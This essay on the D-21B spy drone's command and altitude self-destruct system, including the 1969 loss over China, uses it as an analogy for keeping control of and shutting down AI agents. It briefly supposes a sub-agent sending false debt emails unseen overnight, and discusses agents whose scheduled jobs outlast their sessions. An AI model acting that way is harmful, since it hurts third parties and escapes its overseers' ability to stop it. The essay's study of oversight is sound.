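# Remote Self-Destruct on the D-21B Drone as a Model for Shutting Down AI Agents

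## A spy drone, a software agent and the power to stop them

The Lockheed D-21B was an unmanned American spy aircraft that B-52 bombers launched between 1967 and 1971. It flew a preprogrammed route at more than three times the speed of sound, and nobody steered it remotely. A crew member on the bomber, the launch control officer, checked the drone before release, monitored the start of its flight and could order it by radio to destroy itself.

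AI agents raise a similar problem of control. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and allowed to take many steps towards a goal without approval for each one. People now leave agents to work alone for hours, and somebody has to be able to stop one if it goes wrong. The bomber crew's arrangement is an appealing model because it lets people release a system to work out of reach while keeping a switch to stop it. How well the model suits agents depends on what the crew could actually do with that switch and how closely software resembles an aircraft.

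### What the drone was for

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. President Eisenhower then ended crewed flights over Soviet territory, as The Aviationist's *The Secretive D-21 Drone and Operation Senior Bowl* (2025) recounts, and President Kennedy later said publicly that he would not resume them. This was a problem for the CIA, which was already developing a faster replacement, the A-12. It could cruise above Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound), but it still carried a pilot. According to the CIA's *Archangel*, a history of the A-12, the plane never flew the Soviet missions it was designed for.

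Satellites were the obvious alternative, but in the early 1960s they weren't yet good enough. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Wanted To Turn Skunk Works’ Mach 3 Capable Recon Drone*, they carried little film, could hardly change course once in orbit, and took too long to prepare for launch in a sudden crisis. So in October 1962 the CIA asked the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret design shop under Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, to study a drone that could use the A-12's technology. The project was codenamed Tagboard, and the Air Force took it over in June 1963.

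The political motive remained years after the U-2 affair. *Very High Performance Drone Reconnaissance* (1969), guidance the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued that February, describes the drone's targets as places where crewed flights could cause incidents embarrassing to the US government. John McLucas directed the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the then-secret agency that ran the spy satellites and Tagboard. He wrote that there was no strategically important area "where we are willing to have manned overflight of denied territory". C4ISRNET's *Excavating lessons for tomorrow from the Tagboard drone of the Cold War* (2019) quotes this remark, along with his guess that the State Department would be happier still if the money went to satellites instead of drones.

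The aircraft was about 43 feet long, made mostly of titanium, and powered by a ramjet. A ramjet has no spinning compressor and relies on its forward speed to compress incoming air, so something else has to get it moving very fast before it can work.

*TAGBOARD Program Concept* (Yost, 1968) describes the planned mission. Mission planners would plot the route beforehand on a mainframe computer. The drone's inertial navigation system, which calculated position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, stored up to 32 commands. Most were tied to a latitude and longitude, such as commands to turn, change the camera setting or cut the fuel. The drone would fly about 3,000 nautical miles at Mach 3.3, which takes roughly an hour and forty minutes, while climbing from 80,000 to 95,000 feet. Its navigation could drift by up to 1.5 nautical miles an hour, but this mattered less because the camera could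 photograph up to 14 nautical miles to either side of the track.

The drone took its pictures on film, which had to be physically recovered. Once the drone had flown back out over a safe area, it cut its fuel, descended to 60,000 feet and ejected a hatch weighing about 880 pounds. The hatch held the camera, film and navigation computer, and came down by parachute for a JC-130 transport plane to catch in midair. The rest of the drone kept falling until an explosive charge destroyed it at about 52,500 feet.

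So every flight was one-way, and even a perfect mission ended with the loss of the airframe. Each drone cost around $2.5 million, by McLucas's figure, though the hatch saved the most expensive electronics. The drones were lost by design largely for secrecy, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to make sure that no one ever recovered one intact. There would be no pilot to capture and, if the charge worked, little of the aircraft left to examine.

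### From the M-21 to the B-52

Lockheed at first launched the drone from the back of the M-21, a two-seat version of the A-12 with a pylon between its tail fins, while flying above Mach 3. On the first launch, on 5 March 1966, the drone hung just above the M-21 for a moment before pulling clear. Johnson considered the manoeuvre the most dangerous of any aircraft project in his career. On the third launch, the drone made eight programmed turns and photographed several islands, although its hatch failed to eject. On the fourth, on 30 July 1966, the drone struck the M-21 and both aircraft broke up. The pilot, Bill Park, and the launch control officer, Ray Torick, ejected and came down in the Pacific, where Torick drowned. According to some accounts, including The War Zone's, Johnson turned to the B-52 only after this collision. But according to Geisler, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *Unlocking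 the Mystery of the D-21B*, he had already proposed it to Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber force, as safer, cheaper and able to launch from further afield. After the collision, which left only one M-21, the NRO reviewed the programme and switched to two modified B-52H bombers, according to the CIA's *TAGBOARD Program* (1967).

The B-52 dropped the drone at about 40,000 feet and below the speed of sound, so the new version, the D-21B, needed a rocket underneath to push it up to ramjet speed. The rocket was longer and heavier than the drone. Inside the bomber, two launch control stations replaced the gunner's and electronic-warfare positions. The bomber could carry a drone under each wing, and each station handled one. The officer there had a display of telemetry (data that a vehicle or program sends back about its own state) and a radio for sending commands. The officer could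 order the drone's destruction by radio only for about the first ten minutes of flight. After that, the drone depended on its own trigger.

The D-21B made four flights over China, none of which fully succeeded, according to the National Museum of the United States Air Force's *Lockheed D-21B*. The Air Force cancelled the programme in July 1971, but the NRO did not release its 97 secret records, totalling 659 pages, until March 2019. According to Allman's *New D-21 Secrets Revealed*, they cover early development, fixes for system failures and plans for the missions over China. Readers can use them to check the usual description of the drone against what its operators wrote at the time.

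### What an AI agent consists of

Software is harder to picture than an aircraft, because its parts sit in different places and several of them can exist in many copies.

An agent is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images, and computes what text should come next. The function's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which there are billions or more. A developer sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the output, then stores them in a file. For a large model, the file may take up hundreds of gigabytes, which still fits on a disk that a person can carry. Anyone with the file and enough of the right chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights on servers they own or rent and sell access over the internet. Others publish the file, and copies end up on machines whose owners the developer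 doesn't know.

A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when a fairly ordinary program, which engineers often call a harness, is built around it. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model returns a request in an agreed text format, such as to open a file, run a command or search for a phrase. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to a transcript and sends the transcript back to the model, which returns the next request. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or money. The harness might run on a laptop or a rented server, while the model usually runs in a data centre elsewhere.

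A tool is any function the harness can carry out on the model's behalf. Some tools act only on the machine the harness runs on. Others use outside services, and can send an email, place an order or change a customer's record in a database on another continent. The agent generally needs a credential (a key, token or password) to use these services. A credential is a string of characters, and in the simplest and most common case the service accepts it from any machine until it expires or someone cancels it.

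An instance is one running process of an agent, with its own transcript and its own place in the task. Many instances can run from the same model at once, and they may share the same racks of chips. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It often uses the same weights as the agent that started it, but it has its own transcript and may run on a separate machine.

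### One night's work

Suppose a building-supplies firm wants to know which of last year's invoices it paid twice. At six in the evening, an accountant gives the job to an agent and goes home. The harness runs on a server the firm rents from a cloud company, and the model runs in its developer's data centre. The accountant has given the agent three credentials: one for the firm's document store, one for a company mailbox, and one that can read the firm's bank records but can't move money.

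The agent lists the invoices, finds about 4,000 of them and starts four sub-agents, one for each quarter of the year. Each sub-agent works through scanned pages and matches them to payments. One has a script that can't read a batch of files, so it writes another. A second finds that a credit note is missing and emails the supplier for a copy. The original agent gathers the results, schedules a job to check the mailbox every morning for the supplier's reply, and writes a two-page summary. By eight o'clock the five instances have taken perhaps 2,000 steps between them, all of them logged, but the accountant reads only the summary.

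Nothing went wrong in this routine task, but the accountant approved only the goal and saw only the result. If a sub-agent had started emailing suppliers overnight about debts that didn't exist, a supplier would probably have been the first to find out.

### The analogy

A launching platform is whatever releases a system and may keep some power over it afterwards. For the D-21B, it was the bomber. For an AI agent, it could be the developer who trained the model, the host whose machines run the software, or the deployer who set the agent to work. In the invoice example, these are three different companies, and only the building-supplies firm knows what the agent is supposed to be doing.

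The analogy starts from how the D-21B's designers planned for a flight that would be mostly unsupervised. They decided before launch what would end it, and they gave one person the instruments to monitor the drone and a switch to destroy it. Once destroyed, the drone couldn't resume its mission. Anyone who has left an AI agent running overnight would like to have all of these safeguards, so it seems reasonable to look at a system whose builders thought them through more than fifty years ago.

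Planners had computed the drone's route on the ground, so an officer could tell from the heading, altitude and speed on the display whether it was off course. An agent works out its steps as it goes. The accountant could not have written down the right 2,000 steps in advance, and it's much less clear what "off course" would look like for an agent that has just decided to write a new script. The shutdowns also serve different purposes. Yost describes the drone as an alternative to crewed aircraft that destroys itself if its mission fails over enemy territory. This keeps secret hardware out of foreign hands, while shutting down an agent halts a system that still works and is doing damage. Destroying the drone is also an easier decision, because the airframe would be scrap by the end of the day anyway. The crew would lose only the film and the hatch.

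The most important difference is probably the number of things to stop. Each launch control station dealt with one drone, in one place, over one radio link. The invoice agent ran as five processes on machines belonging to at least two companies, and by morning it had sent an email and left a scheduled job that would keep running after all five had finished. Some of the drone's arrangement may carry over to the agent. The question is which parts do, and which worked only because there was a single airframe to destroy and a single radio link to do it with.

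## What the bomber crew could command, and for how long

The drone carried one self-destruct charge, which either of two triggers could fire. The bomber crew controlled only command destruct, which fired the charge in response to a radio signal sent to the drone. The other trigger, altitude destruct, used onboard pressure switches to fire the charge automatically when the drone descended through a preset altitude.

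The 1968 *TAGBOARD Program Concept* describes both triggers most fully. A draft survives with a covering memo by Lieutenant Colonel Yost. The concept is a plan for how flights should go, written while Lockheed was still testing the drone, so it needs checking against Lockheed's specifications and the NRO's list of launches.

### Before the drop

The crew had the most control while the drone hung under the wing. Lockheed's *Manufacturer's Model Specification* for the D-21B required the officer to test the autopilot, navigation system, camera, electrical power, hydraulics and command receiver (the radio that picked up orders from the bomber) before launch. On the way to the launch point, the officer's station also showed the temperature of the destruct system and the state of the altitude switches. The officer could therefore check the equipment for both triggers before releasing the drone.

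If the officer found a fault that nobody could fix in the air, the rule was to abort. The crew could then carry the drone home or, in an emergency, drop it. According to Lockheed's *B-52H/D-21B Operational Limits and Characteristics During Mated Flight*, the crew could jettison the drone, its rocket or both at any speed and height at which the bomber was allowed to carry them. But if they dropped the rocket first, the airflow made it impossible to drop the drone afterwards.

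### The first ten minutes

The bomber released the drone at 40,000 feet. Five seconds later the drone's navigation system lit the rocket, and sixty seconds after release it armed the destruct charge. If that automatic step failed, the officer could arm the charge by radio.

The concept does not explain the one-minute delay, which may have been meant to protect the bomber. At the end of a normal mission, the altitude switches fired the charge at about 52,500 feet, and the bomber released the drone well below that height. If the charge had been live from the start, it might have gone off right beside the bomber. Waiting a minute gave the drone time to climb away.

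The rocket burned for 90 to 100 seconds and took the drone to about 80,000 feet and Mach 3.3. Explosive bolts then separated the rocket from the drone, which cruised on its ramjet. Throughout, the drone sent the bomber telemetry on its altitude, speed, heading, navigation data, burner pressure, engine inlet condition and whether the rocket had separated. Two antennas on top of the bomber picked up the signal from any direction, so the pilot could turn without losing it.

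The officer compared these readings with minimum values that planners had set. Any reading that fell short "can be followed by command destruct", according to the concept. This allowed the officer to destroy the drone but didn't require it, and the plan included no equipment on the bomber to send the order automatically.

The telemetry switched off automatically ten minutes after launch, when the drone had flown about 300 nautical miles. (The word "ten" is garbled at one point in the scan of the final text but clear in Yost's copy of the March 1968 working draft.) The concept includes no explanation for the cut-off. Secrecy is the obvious candidate, because a steady transmission would have helped an enemy find the drone.

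The equipment could apparently have kept working for longer. On a test flight in January 1968, a drone failed about 550 miles out, and NRO's *Summary of TAGBOARD B-52 Launches* records that its telemetry was lost at that point.

According to the concept, the officer could destroy the drone from the moment of arming until a "destruct disable" command took effect, the drone's receiver went off, or the drone flew out of radio range. In Lockheed's report on mated flight, the officers were likewise responsible through launch and boost and into cruise, until the drone flew beyond radio range. Command destruct had no ten-minute timer of its own, so although the officer could see a fault for ten minutes, the power to act on one may have lasted somewhat longer.

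Some drones may have sent the officer less data. In *TAGBOARD Operational Mission*, a 1969 memo requesting the paperwork for a first flight over southern China or North Korea, McLucas counted three "fully instrumented" drones ready to fly and nineteen others in storage or nearly built. The programme concept included telemetry as standard on the D-21B, so the nineteen may have lacked only extra test instruments. If any of them lacked the basic transmitter, the officer would have had a destruct switch but very little basis for deciding when to use it.

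### The officer's panel

The officer's radio worked at 430 megahertz and had two transmitters, with ten channels in total. The concept lists ten commands. The table shows each command beside whatever normally did the same job, with the channel numbers from the March draft.

| Command | What normally did the job | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Booster ignition, or its inhibition | Navigation system and timers, five seconds after release | 8 |
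| Ramjet ignition | Automatic, shortly before the rocket burned out | not given |
| Booster eject | Automatic, after the rocket burned out | 6 |
| Fuel on | Navigation system or another sensor | not given |
| Destruct arm | Navigation system, sixty seconds after release | 4 |
| Destruct disable | Stored command, or radio from the recovery aircraft | 9 |
| Beacon and telemetry on | Navigation system, near the recovery area | 5 |
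| Fuel off | Navigation system, at a stored position | not given |
| Package eject (the hatch) | Automatic, at 60,000 feet | 7 |
| Destruct | Altitude switches, if the drone descended | 11 |

Most of these commands were back-ups. In the concept, the radio is a second way to start functions that the navigation system or another sensor normally started, and "commanding destruct" is a separate purpose. A crew would normally send a back-up command straight after the automatic one, in case the automatic signal had failed. The destruct command depended instead on the officer's judgement. An officer could destroy a drone that was still flying high and fast, while the altitude switches could fire the same charge only once the drone was coming down.

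The officer had no command to turn the drone, slow it down or call it back. The drone had no landing gear, so it couldn't have landed anyway. If a reading was bad after the rocket had separated, the officer could repeat a failed step, cut the fuel, eject the hatch or blow the drone up.

Two details of the list are uncertain. The March draft has "ramjet and booster ignition", but the final text has "booster ignition inhibit", which would have let the officer stop the rocket from lighting. A second, fainter copy of the final text also has "inhibit", so the word isn't a scanning error. But elsewhere the final text describes the radio as a back-up for lighting the rocket. The list also puts the destruct command on channel 11, although the radio had ten channels. Perhaps the numbering skipped a channel or didn't start at one.

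### What share of the flight this covered

The officer could watch the drone for about 300 of its 3,000 nautical miles, or a tenth of the distance. Three successful test flights that McLucas reported covered between 3,011 and 3,044 nautical miles, so the fraction hardly changes. The officer could watch for ten minutes of a flight that lasted roughly a hundred. Since the charge stayed unarmed for the first minute, the officer had both telemetry and a live destruct command for about nine minutes, or 9% of the flight.

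The share would be smaller, a twelfth, if the range were 3,600 nautical miles, as it reads in the scan of the Joint Chiefs' guidance of February 1969. That guidance survives as an attachment to a complaint about its security markings, NRO's *Improper Marking of BYEMAN Document, BYE 77867-69* (1969). The 6 is probably a misread or mistyped 0, since the programme concept, McLucas and Lockheed all give 3,000.

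None of these records gives the distance at which the drone left command range, so it's harder to say how much of the flight command destruct could have covered. Radio waves at this frequency travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth limits their range. A standard approximation for that limit in nautical miles is 1.23 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in feet. For a bomber at 40,000 feet and a drone at 80,000 feet, that is 1.23 × (200 + 283), or about 600 nautical miles. Even if a ten-watt transmitter could reach that far and the receiver was still on, command destruct would have covered only about a fifth of the flight. The officer would have had no telemetry for the second half of that stretch.

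A tenth of the flight sounds like poor cover, but the faults weren't spread evenly. According to the concept, the monitored stretch was "the most critical part of free flight", and the launch record supports this. The NRO's summary lists fourteen launches between November 1967 and December 1970, of which nine failed in some way. At least four of the nine went wrong within about 160 miles of launch:

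- In November 1967 a drone couldn't sustain its cruise, probably because of a deformed engine inlet, and travelled 134 miles.
- In April 1968 another lost height and speed for lack of thrust and got 150 miles.
- In July 1968 the rocket struck the drone as the two separated and ruptured its fuel tank.
- In February 1969 an autopilot fault ended a flight after 161 nautical miles, by McLucas's figure.

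In August 1968, a fifth drone's engine stayed at minimum power after boost, so its fault probably showed early too. Nearly all of these launches were tests of a new aircraft with known problems, and a mature drone might have failed later in its flight. Still, by monitoring the first ten minutes of flight, the crew caught far more than a tenth of the faults.

It is less clear whether an officer ever used the destruct command. The NRO's summary records that the April 1968 drone "was destroyed", but not how. An officer may have sent the command, but the drone was losing height, so the altitude switches could have triggered its destruction. McLucas wrote that the February 1969 drone "was destroyed in flight", but according to the summary it broke up by itself. On test flights, someone other than the bomber crew could also have been involved, because ships and aircraft on the Pacific test range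 were available to provide safety control all the way to destruction.

The July 1968 accident is better evidence that the radio worked. The hatch "ejected upon command" and a crew recovered it from the water in good condition. The navigation system would not have triggered an ejection that early in the flight, so the command very probably came by radio, though the summary doesn't identify the sender.

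### Turning the receiver off

Once the drone was out of the bomber's range, its navigation system switched off the command receiver. According to the concept, this was to prevent "inadvertent or intentional disruptive commands". The navigation system carried out its stored commands at set latitudes and longitudes, so planners presumably chose in advance where the receiver would switch off, and the drone did not need to detect that it was out of range.

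Switching off the receiver took no control away from the crew, because their commands could no longer reach the drone. Leaving it on would have exposed the drone to other people's transmitters for more than an hour, much of it over hostile territory. Commands on the crew's panel could have done serious harm if someone else had sent them. "Package eject" would have dropped the camera and film by parachute into the country they had just photographed. "Destruct disable" followed by "fuel off" might have brought the drone down without setting off its charge, the outcome its owners most wanted to avoid.

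From then on the drone relied on altitude destruct. The switches responded to the drone's descent, so they did not need to identify the fault. An engine failure, a loss of hydraulic pressure or missile damage would each tend to bring the drone down. McLucas argued that the mission was low-risk partly because a pressure-actuated system would automatically destroy the drone if it malfunctioned over hostile territory.

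The weakness of the switches was that they relied on height to detect failure. A drone that kept its height while flying in the wrong direction would not set them off until something else, such as an empty fuel tank, brought it down. The switches may also have been unreliable just after release. If the rocket never lit, the drone would not climb above the preset height and so could not descend through it. An officer's command may then have been the only dependable way to fire the charge.

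### The recovery crew takes over

The bomber crew didn't pass control directly to anyone. A JC-130 waited in the recovery area with a copy of the flight track, the launch time, and the times and places at which the drone should turn on its beacon and cut its fuel. When the drone reached a stored position, its navigation system switched the command receiver back on, and the JC-130 could then send it commands by radio.

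In between, nobody on the American side could monitor the drone. Its transponder, which answered radar signals, gave the JC-130 the drone's range and bearing from at most about 500 nautical miles away. Excluding that distance and the first 300 miles, a 3,000-mile flight included at least 2,200 unmonitored miles, which the drone covered in nearly seventy minutes.

According to the concept, the recovery crew aboard the JC-130 first had to make the drone safe by sending "destruct disable" before the drone's beacon, telemetry and transponder came on. This was probably meant to protect the film, since the altitude switches would have responded to a planned descent as they would to a crash. The exact order is uncertain because the concept is loosely worded and also lists "destruct disable" among the commands that planners could store in the navigation system.

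The rest of the sequence, from the fuel cut to the final explosion, was automatic, and the recovery crew could repeat the main steps by radio. Ten seconds after the hatch separated at 60,000 feet, the destruct circuit became live again so the altitude switches could fire the charge.

The concept doesn't cover what would happen to the destruct circuit if the hatch failed to eject. If the ten seconds began at ejection, a jammed hatch could have left the charge disabled all the way down, unless the recovery crew rearmed it.

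The command receiver was mounted on the hatch, so once the hatch separated, the rest of the drone could no longer receive commands. The drone's telemetry stopped at the same moment. For the last 7,500 feet, nobody could order the drone's destruction or check by telemetry whether the charge was still working.

The bomber crew could have fired the charge by radio only before the hatch was ejected, unless the drone had a second, unlisted command receiver. Bradley's *Manufacturer's Model Specification* lists the receiver among the equipment on the hatch of the earlier D-21, which flew from the M-21, and the programme concept puts it there on the D-21B too. The concept gives the trigger in the final phase as "altitude/command", which could mean that a radio order would also work after ejection. But Lockheed's specification for the D-21B has "altitude command", with no slash, for that phase, and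 Bradley uses the same wording for the D-21.

The hatch, which carried the most valuable and revealing parts of the aircraft down by parachute, had no destruct charge. The concept and both specifications state explicitly that nobody could destroy the payload once it had left the drone. Planners therefore required every recovery area to lie outside the radar range of communist countries in Europe and Asia. A ship stood by to pick the hatch out of the sea if the JC-130 missed its catch.

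### The memoir and the usual account

Glenn Chapman, an Air Force avionics specialist, prepared the drone's payload and sailed on the recovery ships. In *The D-21B and Project “Senior Bowl”* (2007), he recalls that "very little control" was possible once the drone had left the bomber. He also remembers the "destroy" signal as one of the officer's most important commands, for use when safety or security required instant destruction.

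Both memories fit the records. The officer had few useful options after release, and destruct was the most important. Chapman also correctly recalls that the hatch left before the charge exploded at the end of the flight. But he gives no hint that the destroy signal stopped being available early in the flight, or that the receiver was designed to switch off. He wrote decades later, believing that much of the project was still secret, and he had worked on the payload, not at the launch control station.

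The Joint Chiefs' guidance could mislead a reader in the same way. It allows the officer to destroy the drone "manually anytime" telemetry shows a fault in one of the monitored components. The telemetry condition limits this power to the first ten minutes of the flight, though "anytime" can suggest that it lasted throughout. McLucas wrote more plainly that the officer could destroy the drone "during initial flight stages".

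The launch control officer could make the D-21B self-destruct, but only for ten minutes. The bomber released the drone well outside hostile radar coverage, so the drone probably spent most of that time over the sea. By the time it was over China, its receiver was off and only the altitude switches could fire the charge. Short descriptions of the D-21B usually mention only the officer's command, which overstates the officer's part in keeping the drone out of foreign hands.

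## The drone lost on 10 November 1969

On 10 November 1969 the Air Force sent a D-21B over China for the first time and lost it to a fault that neither destruct trigger covered. The drone flew normally for as long as the bomber crew could still destroy it. When it later went off course, it kept its altitude, so the altitude switches did not activate.

Most of the information about the loss in the released records is in a memorandum for David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, which survives in two drafts. The National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD* (1970) of 9 January includes an estimate of where the wreckage fell. The revised *TAGBOARD* (1970) of 23 January omits the estimate and adds two new safety rules. Secondary accounts usually date the flight to 9 November, probably because of time zones, since they also date the next two missions a day earlier than the NRO did.

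In April 1969 Colonel Frank Hartley, who ran the NRO's office for aircraft and drones, judged in the U.S. Air Force's *TAGBOARD Program Review* (1969) that the drone wasn't yet reliable enough for an operational programme. He proposed three more test launches, but thought he might well recommend going straight to a flight over "denied territory" if the next two succeeded. Both succeeded, in May and July.

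### The flight

After a successful launch, the drone reached its planned 84,000 feet and settled at Mach 3.27. Twelve minutes after release it was about 350 miles away, and its telemetry showed nothing wrong. Fourteen seconds later the telemetry shut off, as planned, so that the drone wouldn't transmit over hostile territory.

The last position fix put the drone 50 miles off Hainan, a large Chinese island, and 80 miles from the mainland. These figures come from the National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Missions* (1970), a summary written in March for Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, and other senior officials. The drone was flying about 32 miles a minute, so the island was just over a minute and a half away.

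The recovery crews never found the drone by sight or by radio, and nobody recovered the hatch. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported nothing that matched the flight.

At first the NRO believed that the drone had flown its whole route and that its beacon had failed near the end. This was a reasonable guess, since the NRO would have received no signal from either a drone with a dead beacon or one on the far side of Asia. Lockheed and Honeywell, which built the navigation system, then ran tests and simulations, and by January they had a different explanation.

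### Why the computer missed point 3

The drone's route was a numbered list of points, each with an action such as changing heading or switching on the beacon. When the navigation computer calculated that the drone had reached a point, it "satisfied" that point, in the NRO's term, and went on to the next. The computer had to satisfy the points in order, so if it never satisfied point 3, it could never satisfy point 4, even if the drone flew directly over point 4.

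To determine when the drone had satisfied a point, the computer calculated a "distance to go", the angle between the drone's position and the next point. For a turn of more than 14 degrees, the computer counted the point as satisfied once this distance fell to a set look-ahead value, presumably because an aircraft at Mach 3.3 has to start a sharp turn well before the corner. For a gentler turn, or none, the distance had to drop below ten miles.

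Point 3 lay 363 miles from the launch point. The drone had no turn to make there, so the ten-mile limit applied. It only had to switch off its command receiver and telemetry.

The computer miscalculated the distance. According to Roadrunners Internationale's *Project Tagboard/Senior Bowl*, an account by former Honeywell staff, the computer was a new machine built around a three-inch magnetic drum. It had little memory and used approximate sines and cosines, which produced errors that varied with latitude and longitude. At point 3 the error was 11.6 miles. Even if the drone was directly above the point, the computer could have calculated a distance of 11.6 miles and kept waiting for it to fall below ten.

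Neither draft includes the formula, but the standard one shows how a tiny slip could have such a large effect:

cos(d) = sin(φ₁) × sin(φ₂) + cos(φ₁) × cos(φ₂) × cos(Δλ)

Here d is the distance as an angle, with one-sixtieth of a degree equal to one nautical mile, φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the drone and the point, and Δλ is the difference in longitude. When the drone is exactly over the point, the right-hand side should equal 1. Cosines hardly change near zero, so the cosine is about 0.9999958 at ten miles and 0.9999943 at 11.6 miles. If the computer used this formula, an error of six parts in a million would turn a distance of zero into 11.6 miles. At a true distance of 100 miles, the same error would shift the answer by less than a mile, so the fault would hardly show until the drone was close to a point.

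Earlier test flights, which took place over the Pacific, hadn't exposed the problem because the ten-mile limit had been wide enough on every one. Strategic Air Command's planners missed it too, because they prepared the mission tape and checked the route on a larger computer that calculated sines and cosines more accurately than the drone's.

### The back-up command

The last telemetry showed the drone nine miles past point 3, but no print-out confirmed that the computer had satisfied that point. The receiver and telemetry switched off only because the B-52 sent a back-up command.

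The NRO's figures are slightly inconsistent. A drone at 350 miles after twelve minutes would be at about 357 miles fourteen seconds later, but nine miles past point 3 is 372 miles. Perhaps someone rounded the 350. By either figure, the drone was within ten miles of the point when the telemetry stopped, so an accurate computer would already have counted the point as reached.

By turning off the receiver, the back-up command also ended the crew's ability to destroy the drone. They couldn't reverse the command because the drone could no longer receive orders. Only the navigation computer could turn the receiver back on, at a later point on the route, and it was stuck at point 3. If the crew had left the receiver on, they might have kept the drone in range for about another 230 miles, or seven minutes, assuming a radio horizon of roughly 600 miles.

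It isn't clear what the crew understood. The launch control officer may have been able to see that the confirmation was missing, or analysts may have discovered this weeks later. Neither draft mentions any discussion of destroying the drone. The back-up command may well have been routine, like most of the commands on the officer's panel. (The programme concept's list of commands doesn't include switching the receiver off, so the list was either incomplete or out of date by 1969.) If it was routine, the officer unknowingly hid the clearest symptom of the fault, because without the back-up the telemetry would have kept running past the point where it should have stopped.

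Even an alert officer would have seen little sign of a fault. The drone's height and speed were normal, and it was still on its planned course because it wasn't due to turn at point 3. The confirmation should have appeared about ten miles before the point, which left roughly 36 seconds to notice that it was missing. In that time the officer would have had to realise that a missed switch-off meant missed turns for the rest of the flight, then blow up an expensive aircraft that seemed to be working perfectly. It's hard to blame anyone for not doing so, but those seconds were probably the crew's last good chance to put the wreckage in the sea.

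### Straight on to the Soviet Union

With the computer stuck at point 3, the drone would probably have flown on in a nearly straight line until it ran out of fuel. It wouldn't have made its later turns, cut its fuel at the planned place or switched on its beacon. This fits the silence in the recovery area.

The drone kept its height as long as the engine ran, so it could fly the wrong way for about eighty minutes without setting off the altitude-destruct switches.

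In the 9 January draft, the NRO estimated that the debris had fallen in an isolated area about 75 miles east of the Aral Sea, in what is now Kazakhstan. The distance is plausible for a drone that flew until its tanks were empty. That area is roughly 2,800 nautical miles from the last fix, and adding the 370 already flown gives a total a little above the drone's design range of 3,000.

The NRO had calculated this position without any sighting to confirm it, and in both drafts it acknowledged that the drone could have broken up or failed anywhere along the line. The 23 January draft no longer included the Aral Sea estimate, and neither did the March summary, so Kissinger and the other recipients would not have learned from the summary that an American spy drone had probably come down in the Soviet Union.

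The Soviets did find the drone. According to later accounts, in February 1986 a CIA official gave a panel from it to Ben Rich, Kelly Johnson's successor at the Skunk Works. The official had got the panel from a KGB agent. These accounts place the crash in Siberia, which doesn't match the NRO's estimate, though they may be using "Siberia" loosely.

By then Soviet engineers had long since studied the wreck. The Soviet government commissioned the Tupolev design bureau to produce a counterpart, the Voron ("raven"). The planned aircraft was almost exactly as long as the D-21, and a Tu-95 bomber would have launched it with a rocket booster. Like the American drone, it would have flown a single preprogrammed mission and dropped its reconnaissance equipment by parachute. A Soviet engine bureau also made use of the D-21's ramjet, which had survived in fairly good condition. Tupolev never built the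 Voron, because the government came to prefer satellites.

The former Honeywell staff write that the destruct charge would leave only "a meaningless residue" of ashes and debris, but enough of this drone survived for a Soviet design bureau to work from. The charge may have fired as intended, or the drone may have broken up before it could fire. In either case, the Soviets got the secret hardware that the self-destruct system was supposed to keep from them.

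### The repairs

Engineers first raised the limit for satisfying a point from ten miles to seventeen, because the worst error they could find anywhere in the Northern Hemisphere was 13.3 miles. When they simulated the worst latitudes and longitudes in the laboratory, the computer satisfied the points every time. The NRO also decided to have Strategic Air Command's tape run through the actual airborne computer before each future mission.

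The 23 January draft adds two "fail safe" rules for the drone's software. Under the rule for overshooting, if the distance to the next point is growing but still under 40 miles, the computer counts that point as reached and carries on. This rule alone would probably have saved the November flight. As the drone passed point 3, the calculated distance would have fallen to about 11.6 miles and then begun to rise, and the computer would have moved on to point 4.

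The other rule was for a drone that had really left its route. If the drone was more than 40 miles from its next point and wasn't getting any closer to it, the computer would shut off the fuel. The drone would then descend, and the altitude switches would fire the charge. The engineers didn't need a new destruct trigger because the rule turned a navigation failure into a descent, which the existing switches could detect.

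The fuel rule could be slow to act. Suppose a drone is 300 miles from its next point and flying 30 degrees off the correct heading. It is still getting closer to the point, so the rule does nothing until the drone draws level with the point. By then the drone has flown 260 miles in about eight minutes and is 150 miles to one side.

The rule also relied on the drone's own estimate of its position. Forty miles was about three times the worst arithmetic error, so errors in the sines and cosines were unlikely to cause a wrong decision. But if the gyroscopes had drifted badly, the computer could have calculated that the drone was on course when it wasn't. The rule didn't account for where the wreckage would land, either. On the November flight, cutting the fuel 40 miles beyond point 3 would probably have brought the drone down on or near Hainan.

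In its March summary, the NRO wrote that the new feature would provide "positive control of the drone's flight path". This overstated the change. The drone would probably end a flight that had gone badly wrong sooner, but the crew had no new commands and no more time to send them.

On 20 February 1970 the Air Force tested the new software over the Pacific. The drone flew 2,969 miles in 93 minutes and reached 95,700 feet, and a JC-130 caught the hatch. The NRO called the test completely successful. The flight was good evidence that the computer could now follow a route. But the fuel cut-off was meant to trigger only if the drone went off course, so the flight could show only that it didn't shut down a healthy drone by mistake.

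The Air Force planned another test that October, a 91-minute flight over Alaska described in Hartley's *TAGBOARD Test* (U.S. Air Force, 1970). It would have tested the computer at much higher latitudes. The NRO's later list of launches doesn't include the flight, so it probably never took place.

### Three more missions

By February 1970 the B-52s had launched thirteen drones and dropped another by accident, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Background Notes* (1970). Twelve of the thirteen were test flights, and five of those were complete successes. D-21Bs then flew three more missions over China.

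On 17 December 1970, a D-21B drone followed its whole route and ejected its hatch, but the parachutes failed and the hatch was lost at sea. The National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Flight Analysis* (1970) traces the failure to a small parachute that should have slowed the hatch from Mach 1.8 to Mach 0.8. The nylon tape reinforcing it was probably weaker than the specification required.

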